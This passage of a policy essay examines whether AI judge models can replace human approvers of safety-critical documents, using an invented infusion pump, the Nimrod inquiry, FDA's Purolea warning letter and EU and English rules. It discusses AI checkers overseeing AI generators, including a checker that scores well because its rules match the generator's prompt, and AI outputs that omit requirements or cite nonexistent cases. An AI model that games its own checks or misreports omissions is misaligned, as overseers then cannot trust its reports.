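Without the tool, people might never make some of the tens of millions of comparisons. A tool that finds even a few defects in those comparisons is useful, but no human review will catch the defects it misses. The company should not record those comparisons as human-reviewed.

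False positives also complicate the reply, because they take reviewers' time. Di Miscio and Saracino would rather have "an annoying alert than an invisible defect", and argue that one unnecessary review is a small burden. That is reasonable for a single alert, but across 10 million comparisons, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 100,000 alerts, and the TD1 rating depends on the attention of the engineers who handle them.

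### When the checker guards a generator

NVIDIA also hopes that its AI reviewers will later catch errors made by AI generators, with people overseeing both. The company would then need a new classification. If it cited the reviewer as a reason to expect that the generator's errors would be detected, a report of "no findings" would do more than supplement a human review.

*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) shows one way a checker can look better than it is in that role. It describes a project by Amazon Web Services and the automotive supplier AUMOVIO to build an assistant that writes and edits automotive code, with a separate checker that developers can run on any code at any time. The checker is separate because the model that wrote the code is poorly placed to judge whether it needs scrutiny. Nine developers tried the assistant for two weeks and reported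 using the checker more than the other tools.

Zinovyeva and colleagues use a checker that compares code with text patterns for rules inspired by automotive coding standards, and they include the same rules in the generator's prompt. The generated C code scored better than the engineers' production code, but they attribute this to the checker's scoring criteria rather than to better code. Their simple patterns can't cover rules that require an understanding of what the code means or how data moves through it, and they say that production use still requires established checking tools. A company that wants to rely on a checker to control a generator should therefore measure how well the checker detects real errors made by that generator, including errors that break none of the rules in the prompt.

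## The case for an accountable human approver, and the objections

After engineers have classified their tools and measured how often the judge model misses defects, some errors probably remain. Somebody has to decide whether to release the item anyway. The argument that this must be a person has four premises:

1. Accepting the remaining risk is a decision about what is tolerable, not only a measurement.
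2. Whoever makes that decision must be able to refuse, answer questions about it and bear its consequences.
3. A judge model or a generated text can do none of these.
4. If a score releases an item automatically, nobody has made the decision for that item.

The conclusion is that a score cannot replace the approver. Approvers may still do their job badly, and several of the objections are about how well they do it.

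### Tolerable risk

Suppose the invented manufacturer corrects SR-112, adds the missing goal about the detector, and finds in bench tests that the detector misses one dangerous bubble in 10,000. Whether that rate is low enough depends on what a second detector would cost, what hospitals would use if the pump came out a year late, and who the patients are. The manufacturer might accept the rate for adults on a ward but refuse it for newborns, who tolerate much less air, without disputing the measurements.

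Under the Ministry of Defence's *SMP10. Safety Requirements and Contracts*, British military projects aim to make risk either broadly acceptable, or tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". To apply the second test, someone has to weigh the cost of reducing the risk further against the benefit. The ministry allows numerical targets but advises caution in using them. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry into the 2006 Nimrod accident, endorses the view of two York researchers that safety cases should focus on decisions to accept risk and to spend money on reducing it.

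A company can turn the judgment into a number, such as one missed bubble in 50,000, and have software apply it. An engineer can ask a language model whether a risk is tolerable and may get a sensible answer. Premise 1 therefore shows that there is a judgment to make, but not that only a human is entitled to make it. The premise also doesn't apply to every check. Whether SR-112 agrees with the clinical analysis is a question of fact, which can be answered without deciding what is tolerable.

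### Why the decision-maker must be able to refuse and answer

A signature carries information about an output only if the approver would have refused to sign a bad one. If the approver signs everything, errors are as common among the signed outputs as among the drafts.

The approver must be open to questions because the document often omits the reasons for accepting a risk. The meaning of a signature can also be unclear. In British military practice, signing a safety case report may mean agreeing that it fairly represents the situation as far as the signer knows, endorsing it as compliant with policy and good practice, or authorising its issue and accepting responsibility. After an accident, investigators need to know which the signer meant.

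People also seem to check more when they expect to be questioned. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors caused by trusting the aid. This supports making approvers explain their decisions more than it supports punishing them, because no student's career was at stake.

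Philosophers usually hold that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have known what might happen. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody in that position, because neither the maker nor the operator can predict what the machine will do. In the pump example, the model's developer knew nothing about the pump, and the engineer who wrote the prompt did not choose 5 seconds. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates several problems that can follow. There may be nobody it is fair to blame, nobody who can explain the outcome to those affected or to the public, and nobody who felt obliged to prevent it.

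An approver can fill these gaps for SR-112 by comparing the draft with the clinical analysis, rejecting it if the two conflict, and explaining the decision later. But if the company names an approver who never sees the clinical analysis, that person is no more able to find the error than the engineer who wrote the prompt, and blaming them for missing it would be unfair.

Some philosophers deny that the gap exists, arguing that people who choose to use an unpredictable system are responsible for that choice. That may well be right about the company, but patients' safety also depends on the later decision to accept or reject this particular requirement.

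### What a judge model lacks

Premise 3 holds even if software blocks a release when a judge model returns "reject", because an engineer who dislikes the verdict can reword the prompt, lower the threshold or run the judge again until the item passes. Managers can put pressure on a human approver too, but the approver can still decline to sign, write down why and take the matter to a regulator.

When investigators ask the judge model to explain its score, it only generates more text, which may not describe how it arrived at the score. They can rerun the judge on the same item, which may tell them more than interviewing an engineer who has forgotten the details. However, rerunning it only tests the judge, and investigators still have no account from anyone who accepted the risk.

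A court can't fine a model, and a professional body can't strike it off. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about claiming a bereavement fare, and the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The case was a small claim and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a company can be held responsible for an output it tried to disown.

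The company can reject SR-112 before the harm occurs only if somebody there has the job of rejecting it. This is a problem for the objection that a company is accountable enough without a named person because it can pay damages, answer a regulator's questions and withdraw a product.

Premise 3 depends mainly on law and institutions, so a more accurate model would not make it false. A future law that gave AI systems property and legal duties might weaken it.

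### When a score releases the item

If the invented manufacturer automatically released every requirement that scored at least 0.9, the "5 seconds" draft, which scores 0.94, would enter the controlled file unread. If investigators later asked why the company had accepted a limit ten times longer than the clinical analysis allows, the company could not explain the decision because no one had considered the limit.

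One objection is that the manager who set the threshold at 0.9 could be the accountable person. That manager could have refused to set one, can explain the choice and can lose their job over it, so they seem to satisfy premise 2.

This objection is partly right, and it narrows the conclusion. The manager accepted a process expected to let through a certain number of wrong outputs, such as 20 in 10,000, but did not accept SR-112 itself and had no opportunity to notice what was wrong with it. Premise 4 is true almost by definition, and the dispute is about which items need their own decision. Requirements that control a serious hazard do, because a single wrong one can kill a patient however low the overall error rate is. For items with minor consequences, a person may be able to approve the rule instead of each output.

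### People approve without checking

Most of the relevant experiments come from medicine. The 2025 randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* recruited physicians with some AI training from several institutions in Pakistan. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group received error-free advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, gives an enrolment of 50, and the results cover 44. Assessors who did not know the physicians' groups graded the answers. Physicians with error-free advice scored about 85% on average, compared with about 73% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was about 14 percentage points.

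These physicians were trained and free to ignore the advice, but that was not enough to protect them. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. Approving a requirement also differs from diagnosing a written case, because an approver starts from a finished draft, which may make it harder to form an independent view.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually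 often, so the figures do not predict error rates in a clinic. The sequence is still worrying for the pump, because a model that has drafted good requirements for months builds the same kind of trust before it writes "5 seconds".

In ordinary care the results look less extreme. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart traces that a machine had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases.

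*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which the researchers tried to tell from the clinical notes alone which physicians had received the chatbot's help, and did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnosis, test orders or treatment plans. They consider this compelling evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. It is weaker evidence that the physicians checked those assessments, because a physician who copied a correct one might write much the same notes as one who reached it independently.

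People can also fail to benefit from good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. If approval works the same way, an approver could make an accurate model's output worse. The risk is smaller when the approver can only accept or refuse, since refusing a good requirement usually only causes delay, and larger when the approver also edits the text.

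None of this makes a judge model able to answer for a decision, so premises 2 and 3 still hold. But if a company's approvers catch nothing, they provide accountability but no protection, and the company cannot cite their signatures as evidence that the pump is safe.

One possible remedy is to tell people how far to trust each piece of advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. According to the registration details on Syfrah, the physicians who received the nudge saw the model's baseline accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Such a signal is useful only to the extent that it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If the pump's manufacturer based the colours on its judge scores, SR-112 would presumably be green, and the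 approver would pay less attention to the item that needed it most.

### People cannot read everything

Reading all 10,000 of the pump's generated outputs closely would take one person months. An approver can rely on other people's reviews for most of them, but has to examine the facts that a serious risk depends on. For each output that controls a serious hazard, the approver has to read the requirement, the source of its limit, and any doubts that reviewers have left open. If there are 300 such outputs and each takes 20 minutes, the approver needs 100 hours, or about two and a half working weeks, which is a long time but feasible.

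Haddon-Cave complains that military safety cases were too long, partly to justify consultants' invoices and partly to give the reports a "thud factor". A generative model makes extra pages easy to produce, so the temptation to pad is now greater. Haddon-Cave recommends that safety cases be succinct, accessible, proportionate and easy to understand, with few documents. He also wants organisations to write their own, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. If a company still can't give its approvers enough time, it should release fewer items or record that nobody approved them individually.

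### Who absorbs the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

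An approver can easily end up in this position. Suppose the invented manufacturer expects its approver to sign 60 requirements an hour, provides only generated summaries of the sources, and gives any requirement the approver refuses to a colleague who is more likely to sign. If a patient then dies, the approver's name is on SR-112, although the people who set the workload had more influence on the outcome.

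This is a strong objection to appointing an approver without giving them any control, but a weaker one to having an approver at all, because removing the approver would neither reduce the workload nor supply the missing sources. It does mean that an inquiry also has to examine whoever decided how much time and information the approver would have.

### The Nimrod signatures

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Haddon-Cave's inquiry, concluded that the most likely fuel source was an overflow during refuelling. The fuel had ignited on a hot-air duct. The aircraft's safety case, written between 2001 and 2005, listed the fire risk from the duct as Hazard H73.

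Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the Review's executive summary, which describes what the three organisations involved did.

| Organisation and role | What it signed or declared | What its people had read or knew |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, author of the first two phases | At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that the work was complete and ready for sign-off | It had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not disclose the scale of this |
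| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, customer and author of the third phase | It signed off BAE Systems' work, then classed H73 as "Tolerable" | It had not read the reports carefully or otherwise checked the work |
| QinetiQ, independent adviser | It signed off BAE Systems' work | It had not read any of the reports |

H73 was among the hazards that BAE Systems had left open and unclassified. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports that the project team's leader did not take reasonable care in signing off the safety case, and that the officer who should have managed its production had handed the task "wholesale" to a civilian safety manager who was too inexperienced for it. It also reports that the task manager at QinetiQ signed reports, or approved their signing, without reading them. Haddon-Cave later said that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint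 session on a warm afternoon.

The Nimrod case is hard to reconcile with the view that a named approver makes a product safe. The decision to call H73 tolerable was the kind premise 1 describes, and people with the authority to refuse made it badly. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The radiologists who saw 10 correct suggestions in a row may have made a similar mistake on a much smaller scale.

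The case also supports automation to some extent. A conventional program could have counted the hazards marked "Open" and prevented anyone from closing the file while any remained. This would have made it much harder to overlook that nobody had properly assessed the fire risk, though it would not have settled whether the risk was tolerable.

Accountability did help after the accident. Haddon-Cave's inquiry could establish who had signed, what they had read and what BAE Systems had failed to disclose. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted "full responsibility" for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised. Following the Review's recommendations, the government created an independent regulator for military air safety, the Military Aviation Authority, which the MAA External Audit Panel dates to 1 April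 2010. Personal consequences were less certain, as the project team's leader had been promoted and was still serving when The Independent's article appeared. If approvers do not expect consequences, the part of premise 2 that relies on them gives approvers little reason to check.

The people who signed may also have been a moral crumple zone, but the Review did not criticise them alone. *XV230 Chapter 13*, a copy of one of the Review's chapters, describes how constant reorganisation and savings targets pushed safety down the agenda. Haddon-Cave criticised two successive four-star heads of defence logistics who had presided over the cuts. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a website hostile to the Review, alleges that he ignored failures dating back to the mid-1980s and so blamed the named officers for problems they had inherited. The site is partisan and its allegation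 needs independent evidence, but it shows that an inquiry's choice of starting date can affect who gets the blame.

### What makes approval more than a signature

An approver needs knowledge and control to catch an error, and these also make it fair to hold the approver responsible. Knowledge requires competence, time and access to the sources, while control requires independence and the power to refuse. A test with planted errors shows whether these conditions work in practice.

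| Condition | For the approver of SR-112 | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Understands the hazard and can interpret the clinical analysis | Partial: experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better, but still gave wrong ratings more than half the time |
| Time | Can compare the limit with its source before the deadline | None of the experiments above varied the time available |
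| Access to sources | Has the clinical analysis itself, not only a generated summary | Not tested above, but the error cannot be found from the draft alone |
| Independence | Did not write the draft and does not gain from its early release | Not tested above |
| Power to refuse | Can stop the release, with no second approver to overrule a refusal quietly | Not tested above, but a signature means nothing without it |
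| Tested ability to catch errors | Finds a known share of planted errors | Indirect, from experiments on rare targets |

Competence and authority on paper are easy to provide. According to the Ministry of Defence (2022), people with formal safety delegations, such as competent team leaders and chief engineers, may act as the final signatory for its equipment organisation before major safety approvals. The Nimrod project team also had a leader with authority to sign. QinetiQ was independent in name, but this was useless because the people who signed had not read the reports. A company that checked only job titles and reporting lines would have missed both failures.

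Planted errors are a more direct test, and there is good reason to think approvers need them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for objects in cluttered images. People missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Reading a requirement is a different task, so these rates may not carry over. But if approvers also miss more errors when errors are rare, a better generator would make each remaining error more likely to pass. Airport security has long inserted fake images of weapons into X-ray scans, partly to keep screeners alert and partly to measure what they miss.

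For the pump, a colleague could put "5 seconds" back into a copy of SR-112 and send it through the normal approval process, with a lock that keeps the copy out of the controlled file. The approver should know that such tests happen but not when. A handful of tests is enough to expose someone who signs everything, because an approver who catches half of such errors has only about a 3% chance of missing five in a row.

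Measuring an approver precisely takes many planted errors. Someone who catches 16 of 20 scores 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. A company could combine results from several approvers to learn how well its approval process works, although the average might hide one person who never checks.

The planted errors also have to include omissions. For example, a colleague could remove the goal about bubbles that the detector misses, and the branch would still be tidy and fully cited. An approver who always notices the wrong stop time but never the missing goal is ready to approve requirements like SR-112, but not yet the argument for G2.

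## What regulators require of the person who approves

Some regulators specify who must approve, what that person has to accept and what record they must leave. These demands vary considerably across four sets of rules: those for drug manufacturing in the United States and in the European Union, the English standard for health software, and the EU's AI Act. The drug rules don't apply to the invented pump, which is a medical device, but they are still relevant because a misplaced decimal point in a drug specification is the same kind of error as the "5 seconds" in SR-112.

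### The Purolea warning letter

FDA inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, in late October 2025. On 2 April 2026 it sent the owner a warning letter, a formal notice that lists violations and demands a written response within 15 working days. The letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), has a subsection on the inappropriate use of AI. According to BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*, it appears to be the first warning letter to deal explicitly with AI in drug manufacturing. Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) notes that earlier letters about AI concerned whether the AI system was a medical device.

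Purolea told the investigators that it used AI agents to help comply with FDA's regulations. The agents had created its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which are the instructions for making each product.

The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without first doing process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what the specification requires. When they pointed this out, the firm said it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent "never told" it. FDA recorded this as an example of overreliance on AI.

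FDA also found that Purolea violated 21 CFR 211.22(c), the rule on who approves procedures and specifications, by failing to review the generated documents. FDA did not cite a wrong number or false statement in any of them, and the failure to review them would have been a violation even if they had all been correct.

If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for such work, an "authorized human representative" of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. This review might not have prevented the process validation failure. The AI agent's error was an omission, so the review protects patients only if the reviewer knows the regulations independently of the AI.

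The AI finding was a small part of the letter. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the plant, and a loading door that opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outside. Purolea had released products without testing them for harmful microorganisms. It had not properly tested its ingredients, including some at risk of a kind of contamination that has killed people elsewhere. Its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release. FDA also classed two of the products, sold for shingles and genital herpes, as unapproved new drugs.

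A firm with that record could expect a warning letter whether or not it used AI. Purolea had already stopped production when FDA wrote, and the letter does not attribute the stoppage to the AI finding. James Boiani, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, told BioSpace that he considered the letter "a traditional action where AI is heavily involved". He also blamed the problems on replacing people with software. The firm's reply about process validation supports this, but the letter does not connect AI with the insects or the untested ingredients.

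### Approval under the US drug rules

The rule that Purolea broke is much older than generative AI. *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* (eCFR, as of August 2026) requires a drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit. The unit must approve or reject all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. It also has the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs.

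The rule gives this job to a unit, not a named individual, and does not use the word "human". Elsewhere, the regulations define the unit as any person or organisational element that the firm designates for the purpose. A lawyer might stretch this definition to cover approval software. FDA rejects that reading in its warning letter to Purolea, but such a letter applies existing rules to one firm and does not bind others as a regulation does.

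The argument looks weak for another reason, which is that neighbouring rules plainly expect people:

- **Master records.** One person must prepare, date and sign each master production record by hand, and a second must independently check, date and sign it, under eCFR's *§ 211.186 Master production and control records*. Separate rules cover electronic signatures.
- **Automated steps.** If automated equipment performs a significant step, the batch record must identify the person who checked that step, according to FindLaw's *§ 21.211.188 Batch production and control records*.
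- **Batch release.** The quality control unit must review and approve all production records before the firm releases a batch, under eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review*.

The first of these rules matters here because Purolea's AI agents had created master production records. It is unclear whether someone who signs a generated record has "prepared" it, but two people must sign it either way.

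Michael Davis, the acting director of FDA's drug centre, has since repeated the demand for human clearance and made it slightly stricter. He asked for an "expert" human representative to clear the output before anyone acts on it. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes his remarks from a trade publication.

The article, from Boiani's firm, suggests that the amount of review could fall as the company shows the AI tool to be more reliable. It warns that without a standard for how much review is enough, quality staff who may be held responsible have every reason to keep checking everything. That would remove much of the time saving.

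The existing rule covers *all* procedures and specifications that affect the drug's quality, so the unit cannot approve a random sample and accept the rest based on a judge model's score. A manager's decision to release everything above a threshold would not satisfy the rule either. The rule leaves open how deep each review must go. FDA told Purolea that the purpose of the review is to ensure that the documents are accurate and comply with the rules, so the reviewer needs the sources as well as the generated text.

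A judge score doesn't reduce this duty under FDA's wording. If an AI agent produced the score, it is another output that a person has to review. FDA also seems to want more than human review. Vernessa Pollard, who chairs the FDA regulatory practice at the law firm DLA Piper, told BioSpace that the agency expects companies to validate the software for each specific manufacturing use.

### The European draft on AI in drug manufacturing

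The European text, *Annex 22*, is more explicit about generative AI but is still a proposal. It would add six pages on AI to the guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards that drug factories must meet. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates, and the European Commission consulted on it jointly from July to October 2025.

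The draft covers models that learned from data but no longer change in use, and that always give the same output for the same input. It would bar other models from critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It explicitly includes large language models and other generative AI in that bar. Companies could still use them in non-critical work, where adequately qualified and trained staff "should always be responsible" for ensuring that the outputs suit their intended use.

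The stated reason for the exclusion is that the output can vary. When a model is repeatable, a test result shows the company what the model will do if it gets the same input again. But a repeatable model can still be wrong, and one that wrote "5 seconds" once would write it every time. Engineers can also set some language models to give nearly repeatable answers, which weakens the stated reason. The exclusion would still apply to those models because the draft names language models as a class.

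It is less clear whether a drafting tool counts as a critical application. A drug specification affects product quality, so a strict inspector could treat drafting one as critical and forbid what Purolea did, even with careful review. A lenient inspector could reply that the generated text has no *direct* impact until a person approves it. The examples in the draft, predicting and classifying data, do not settle the question.

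The draft also leaves signature requirements to other European rules. Under the existing GMP guidelines, appropriate and authorised persons approve, sign and date documents containing instructions. EU medicines law also requires a Qualified Person, a named individual with prescribed qualifications and experience, to certify each batch before release. Annex 22 would add responsibility for the model's outputs to these duties.

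The most unusual requirement in the PIC/S annex concerns how well people review. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, PIC/S would require it to define that person's responsibility, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the person's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Depending on the risk, staff might have to review or test every output. Nothing else in the four regimes comes closer to requiring a test with planted errors. But these clauses apply to the models the annex covers, and for generative AI a company need only consider them where applicable.

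Checking every output separately may not be enough, as a case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* suggests. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations, which are departures from approved manufacturing procedures. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. When they compared several months of results, they found that the tool had never given a high rating to one packaging site, although some of that site's deviations should have been rated high risk. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it looked for words such as "sterile".

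This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the mechanism is believable and would affect any approver who sees one item at a time. In the invented pump project, someone could approve 50 plausible time limits without noticing that the model always rounds up. The approver therefore needs to see patterns across outputs as well as each item.

### Industry's case for a risk-based rule

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments. EMA (2026), the European Medicines Agency's notes of a February meeting with industry associations, records that the associations asked for a more flexible approach, which would allow generative AI in critical applications if a robust risk-based framework supported it. The regulators took no position and said they were there to listen.

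Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, gives one of the better arguments against a ban. Drug factories already depend on people, who may reach different conclusions from the same information on different days. The industry controls that variability through training, procedures, monitoring and named accountability. Drapeau would treat AI similarly and assess a particular person using a particular version of a system for a particular task. The assessment would include whether the reviewer can spot a fabricated reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure.

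Drapeau admits that several of the draft's controls do not fit language models. A company cannot show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. The probabilities a model assigns to words do not measure whether a statement is true. The draft would also require a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, but he thinks most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human processes.

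The comparison with people also fails when a model makes the same mistake everywhere. An employee who misjudges packaging deviations affects only the cases they handle, whereas Bhandari's tool misjudged them for a whole site. Industry is right that a blanket exclusion treats an unreviewed decision and a draft that an expert checks line by line as equally unacceptable. But its alternative depends heavily on reviewers catching errors, and the trials with physicians and radiologists show that they often miss them. A risk-based rule would also need to require evidence of how well reviewers catch errors.

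According to EMA's event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asked experts at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 how far companies could rely on guardrails and what human oversight they would still need. Guardrails are controls that prevent, detect or contain a model's errors. EMA also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

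EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists only people from industry associations as leaders of the six topics, including human oversight and accountability, although EMA also invited academics and other regulators. The group drafting the annex reviewed the contributions in a closed session on the second day.

In February EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027. Drapeau reports that the inspectors aim to send a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026, which fits the later date. Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft on 4 November 2026. PIC/S revised its own guide in September 2026 but updated only the annex on retained product samples. Drapeau thinks the exclusion may not remain in the final text, and the workshop suggests that EMA is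 at least reconsidering it, but the July 2025 wording is still the published proposal.

### The clinical safety officer in English health IT

The English standard, DCB0129, is the only one of the four that requires a safety case. It applies to manufacturers of health IT systems for the NHS in England, and its 2018 version was issued under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. NHS England has since begun reviewing the standard, so manufacturers should check which version applies before relying on these details.

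Under the 2018 version, the manufacturer keeps a hazard log, develops a clinical safety case and summarises it in a clinical safety case report at defined points in the product's life. Senior management must nominate a clinical safety officer, who approves each report. The officer must be a suitably qualified and experienced clinician with current professional registration and knowledge of risk management.

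The standard's requirements for the officer are hard to reconcile with automated approval, although it does not discuss generative AI. A language model cannot hold a medical or nursing registration, and an officer who holds one can lose it. Senior management remains accountable overall for the product, which makes it harder for a company to put all the blame on the officer.

The officer's approval covers the report, which may summarise thousands of requirements and tests. Suppose the invented manufacturer also sells software that shows infusion data on hospital computers, and a model drafts a requirement with the wrong delay before an alarm appears. Engineers might approve that requirement under company procedures, and the officer might see only a sentence saying that the software displays alarms promptly. A conscientious officer would ask for the delay and its clinical justification, but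 the Nimrod signatures show the danger of approving a summary without checking the evidence behind it.

Clinicians can also judge some errors better than others. A nurse or doctor can tell whether a delayed alarm would matter on a busy ward, but may depend on engineers to show that the software meets the limit on alarm delay.

A companion standard, DCB0160, puts similar duties on the organisation that deploys the system, such as a hospital, which needs its own clinical safety officer. This officer can examine how the software is used locally, including the equipment and staffing, which the manufacturer's officer cannot know for every ward.

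### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Whether a system legally counts as high-risk depends on what it is for. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

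Overseeing a running system differs from approving a document. A document stays unreleased until someone approves it, whereas a running system usually continues if its overseer does nothing. The overseer also cannot review the system's next output in advance, because it does not exist yet. A nurse overseeing a pump that generates advice therefore needs a clear display and a stop button more than a signature page.

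Article 14 therefore allows a system to produce outputs that nobody has individually accepted, as long as people can oversee it effectively. It makes one exception, for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in policing and border control. The Act also requires these systems' logs to record who confirmed each identification. These rules come close to requiring approval of each output, which shows that the legislators knew how to write such a requirement.

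Article 14 would probably not apply to the model that drafted SR-112. A drafting tool does not become a high-risk system merely because the product it helps to design is dangerous. A model built into the pump to control the flow could well be high-risk, but Article 14 would then concern oversight of the flow control in use. The engineers' reason for having someone approve the written requirement would still have to come from elsewhere, such as a device regulation or their own procedures.

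The AI Act has been law since August 2024, but these duties do not apply yet. According to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products regulated under Annex I. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

### Which texts rule out automated approval

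| Regime | Who approves | What they approve | Record required | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug manufacturing: 21 CFR 211.22 and related rules | The quality control unit, which FDA told Purolea must act through an authorised human | All procedures and specifications that affect drug quality, and production records before batch release | Master records signed by one person and checked and signed by a second; batch records that name who checked automated steps | In force |
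| EU drug manufacturing: draft Annex 22 | Qualified, trained staff take responsibility for generative AI outputs in non-critical work; no generative AI in critical work | Whether the outputs suit their intended use | Records of human review where the company has tested a model less; optional for generative AI | Draft, with publication planned for early 2027 |
| English health IT: DCB0129 | The clinical safety officer, a registered clinician | Each clinical safety case report | Hazard log, safety case and approved reports | 2018 version in force when NHS England began its review |
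| EU AI Act: Article 14 | No general approver; assigned people oversee the system in use | No individual outputs, except remote biometric identifications, which two people confirm | Automatic logs, which name the people who confirmed a biometric identification | Law in force; high-risk duties apply from December 2027 and August 2028 |

The most direct statement against automated approval is FDA's demand that a human clear any output from Purolea's AI agents, but FDA made it in a letter to that one firm. The regulation behind the letter only implies that a human must approve, by giving a unit the responsibility to approve or reject. The US rule on master production records comes closer to an explicit requirement because it calls for signatures from two people.

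DCB0129 also rules out automated approval by implication, because only a registered clinician can be the clinical safety officer. The 2018 version does not mention a model acting in that role.

Draft Annex 22 would explicitly bar generative AI from critical decisions. It would allow some automated decisions by other models, since its example of a model that a company could test and use sorts products into "accept" and "reject". A Qualified Person would still have to certify the batch.

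Article 14 expressly requires human confirmation only for remote biometric identification. For other high-risk systems, it requires that a person be able to intervene, so a company could comply without anyone approving any output.

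## The unalterable record an approver needs

An approval covers one version of an item, so it gives no protection if a different version goes into use. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), a lawyer told Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal that he had filed the wrong version of a document. His normal process was to have AI software research and draft a document, then verify every citation and revise the text. He said he had done this and removed the false citations, but had then made his final edits in the wrong version and filed the AI's first draft. That draft cited a case that does not exist and others that did not support his argument.

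The court treated the lawyer's account as an allegation rather than an established fact. It held that filing the wrong draft would not excuse the failure to verify the citations, and it referred him to the Florida Bar for possible discipline. It also read the revised petition that he said he had meant to file. That version left out the law that defeated his argument, which had been settled since at least 1979.

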